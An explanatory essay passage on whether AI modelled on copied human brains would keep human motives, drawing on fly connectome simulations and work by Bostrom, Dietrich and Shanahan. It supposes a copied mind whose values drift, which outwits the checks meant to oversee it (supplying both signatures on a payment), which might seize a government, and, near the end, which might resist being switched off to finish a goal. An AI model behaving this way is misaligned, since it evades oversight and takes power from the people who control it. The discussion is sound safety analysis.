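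The company's technical account is much more modest. A few neurons in the brain model set the simulated fly's speed and direction or trigger actions like grooming, and separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, turn these signals into body movements. The team set by hand how strongly the brain's signals affect the body. What the simulated fly sees has little effect on what it does, and the model largely leaves out learning and hunger.

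Two weeks later, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team connected a virtual fly's body to a model of a worm's nervous system. After they trained the combination, the worm's wiring could control the fly's body, as The Transmitter reports in *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. Lifelike movement in such a video is therefore poor evidence that a brain model works like a fly's brain, just as a language model's fluent explanation of carrying the 1 is poor evidence that it did the sum that way.

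Researchers at Janelia, an institute in Virginia, have better evidence because they compared neural activity in a virtual fly with that in living flies. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a Chinese news report, describes a model that links the wiring of the nerve cord to each of the fly's 96 leg muscles and to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, the neurons that carry commands down from the brain were active in patterns like those in living flies. Activating these neurons as the virtual fly walked forward made it turn.

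Running a model of a nervous system can also help people understand it. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026) activated neurons in a model of the fly's nerve cord to see which ones made the legs move rhythmically. They then pruned the network to a circuit of three neurons that can generate the rhythm. It is unclear whether such methods could explain a person's reasons for a decision such as moving house.

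Mapping a whole human brain is far beyond present methods. The largest piece that researchers have mapped in this detail is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain, and they have fully checked only 104 of its 16,000 or so neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that human checking alone would cost $7–21 billion for a mouse brain. AI has since taken over much of that checking. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates a budget of $100 billion for mapping a whole human brain, assuming the price falls to about a dollar per neuron.

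### Whether the motives would survive

The fly models suggest how copying might corrupt a person's motives, as Bostrom warns it could. Researchers are best at copying the brain's wiring, but motives also depend on features of the brain that they copy badly. Eon Systems points out that hunger, arousal, recent experience and signalling chemicals change how a real fly responds to the same input. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most brain models still leave out these chemicals. So a copy of the nurse might remember every patient's name but no longer care about the patients.

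It would be hard to tell whether copying had changed someone's character. Sandberg and Bostrom ask that a copy of an individual have activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's. A person whose character had changed after a stroke might well meet that standard. They also describe a personalised Turing test, in which people who knew the original can't tell the copy's answers from the person's. Friends of a copied nurse would notice if she had forgotten their birthdays, but they would be less likely to notice a change that showed only when she had great power, because they have never seen her in that position.

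A faithful copy might also change once it was running, because its life would be unlike anyone's. If it ran a thousand times as fast as a brain, it would live through a year in under nine hours, and a friend's five minutes of typing would feel like a wait of about three and a half days. Years in prison or high office can change people's values, and nobody knows how a life like this would affect them. Bostrom observes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are. A copied human might therefore allow a change in its values that a paperclip maximiser would resist.

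### Enhancement and the loss of likeness

Engineers would have to enhance a copy of an ordinary person to make it superintelligent, and each improvement would make it less like the people trying to predict it. Those people could try to imagine themselves in the copy's place, but this would probably fail first for its reasoning. Someone who can keep only a few things in mind at once can't imagine what it is like to keep five hundred in mind. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves would have to play chess as well as it did, and anyone who could predict all of the copy's decisions would likewise have to be as capable as the copy. Imagining oneself in its place would therefore help least when the copy was most capable, which is also when a wrong prediction could do the most harm.

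A copied mind's aims might remain easier to predict than its actions. Someone who suddenly became brilliant at mathematics would presumably still love their children, and Bostrom allows that a copy might keep some of its motives even as a superintelligence. Friends could then predict that the copy would try to protect its children, but not how. A parent of ordinary ability might move to a safer neighbourhood, while one with vastly greater abilities might take over the government.

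Defenders of emulation could propose enhancing the copy in small steps and having people who know it well check its character after each step. These checks would probably catch sudden changes but might miss gradual ones, because each version would seem much like the last. Comparing the copy with the original would also get harder as the copy began to face decisions no human had faced.

### Familiar faults

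People share a cognitive architecture and still deceive and surprise one another. Con artists succeed partly because they have the same kind of brain as their victims and can imagine what would reassure them. A copied human mind and the people around it could simulate each other's thinking equally well, but enhancement might leave the copy able to predict people who could no longer predict it.

A human template also brings human vices. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, note that human groups have undesirable traits with very long evolutionary histories. They doubt that a society would still seem recognisably human if it stopped promoting immoral leaders and following them enthusiastically.

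The best reply is that familiar faults are easier to guard against than unfamiliar ones. People know a great deal about greed, vanity and resentment, and have devised protections against them, such as requiring two signatures on large payments and barring judges from trying their own relatives. Nobody has comparable experience with a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of π. Engineers could also choose to copy someone with a long record of kindness. And because people want many things, including other people's company, even a rather selfish copy would have reasons not to destroy humanity.

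This is a good reply if the copy has roughly human ability. But the usual protections work partly because wrongdoers are no cleverer than the people who check on them, and because each wrongdoer can be in only one place at a time. A copied mind that could duplicate itself might provide both signatures on the payment.

### Human-like design without a copied brain

A weaker proposal is to build AI on the principles of human thinking without copying anyone's mind. Banerjee's slides, *When Planes Fly Better Than Birds*, list interpretability, alignment and trust as advantages of architectures such as ACT-R and Soar, but give no evidence for them. Banerjee suggests choosing a design to suit its use and doesn't think all AI should be built this way, since planes fly without flapping their wings.

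The claim about interpretability is plausible for a simple machine, such as the robot that kept closing the refrigerator door. An engineer could inspect what was in its working memory when it decided to close the door, because its designers built it from parts they could label. But a program that calculates income tax from a list of rules is just as easy to inspect, though it is nothing like a mind. A human brain is extremely hard to read, even though its architecture is fully human. Even labelled parts may not help much if a system has billions of them.

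Trust is an advantage only if the machine deserves it, and Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment suggests that a human-like appearance can mislead people about a machine's abilities. A human-like architecture might make people's guesses about those abilities more accurate if it also gave the machine human-like strengths and mistakes, but the machine would then lose some of what makes machines useful.

Dietrich and colleagues therefore think AI should complement human minds instead of replicating them. They argue that there are already plenty of humans, and that machines are most valuable where people are weak. People get distracted while driving and resist evidence against their beliefs, and a machine that thought as they do would probably do the same.

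They also object on moral grounds. A machine with a human-like psychology could suffer and would probably fear death, so creating one to do unpleasant work would amount to creating a slave. This objection is strongest against a copied brain, and it undermines the safety case for one. To find out whether the nurse's motives had survived, engineers would want to put copies of her in frightening situations, watch what they did and then delete them. Making the copies more faithful would make these tests more informative but also morally worse.

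Dietrich and colleagues do want machines to resemble people in one respect, as good team members. A machine should recognise when it needs help, know what its human colleagues can and can't do, explain its actions and care about other people's goals. None of this obviously requires a human architecture. The cooks in Overcooked learned to work with partners unlike themselves, though they didn't have to explain anything. Caring is harder, because designers don't know how to make sure that a machine cares about people's goals. Supporters of emulation can fairly say that human brains are known to produce this kind of care at least some of the time.

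### A mind without a self

*Satori Before Singularity* (Shanahan, 2012) asks what a cognitive architecture would be like if it were better than the human one, not just faster or larger. Shanahan argues that human architecture commits people to a deep division between subject and object, a self "in here" and a world "out there". He sees signs of this division in the fear of death and in philosophers' long-running arguments about how the mind relates to the body. On this view, a machine based on the human design would have the same limitation, so emulation could produce a faster human mind but not a better kind of mind.

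Shanahan reaches this view by starting with a creature that can distinguish how things seem from how they are. Such a creature can form theories and test them. It can also wonder whether everything it sees is an illusion, as Descartes did before concluding "I think, therefore I am". Shanahan suggests that an AI could go through this stage and reach what he calls a post-reflective condition, in which such questions no longer trouble it.

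To make this easier to imagine, he adapts an example from the philosopher John Campbell, in which creatures regularly split in two or merge, passing on their memories, but last long enough in between to follow a train of thought. Such a creature might conclude "there is thought" instead of "I think", and it wouldn't worry about whether it would survive being copied. Software could split and merge much more easily than an animal, and copied human minds might do so too. Bostrom suggests that a population of programs that could swap memories and alter their personalities might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate people. Emulations might then gradually lose the division that Shanahan expects them to inherit.

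Shanahan argues that this may be the only path to a superior kind of mind, but his argument depends on speculation that advanced thinking requires a particular kind of organisation, and he says he is not making a forecast. Even if he is wrong, his example is useful because it describes a mind that lacks or alters a feature people rarely think of as optional.

People could probably work with such a mind. It would still investigate the world rationally, and it could still tell itself from others, a practical ability that Shanahan distinguishes from the metaphysical idea of a self. Splitting and merging would complicate any promises it had made, but companies also split and merge, and their customers can usually find out which company is responsible for earlier commitments. People might also partly understand it. Shanahan explains it in ordinary English and finds similar ideas in Buddhism and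 in Wittgenstein's later philosophy, although he also cites Wittgenstein's lion to suggest how inscrutable a superior AI might be.

Predicting the machine's behavior by simulation, or imagining oneself in its place, would be risky. Someone who imagined being switched off would feel dread and might wrongly attribute that dread to the machine. Shanahan sees no particular reason why such a mind would want to reproduce or modify itself. But an observer using the intentional stance would still ask what it was trying to achieve, since it might resist being switched off in order to finish a goal, even without fearing death.
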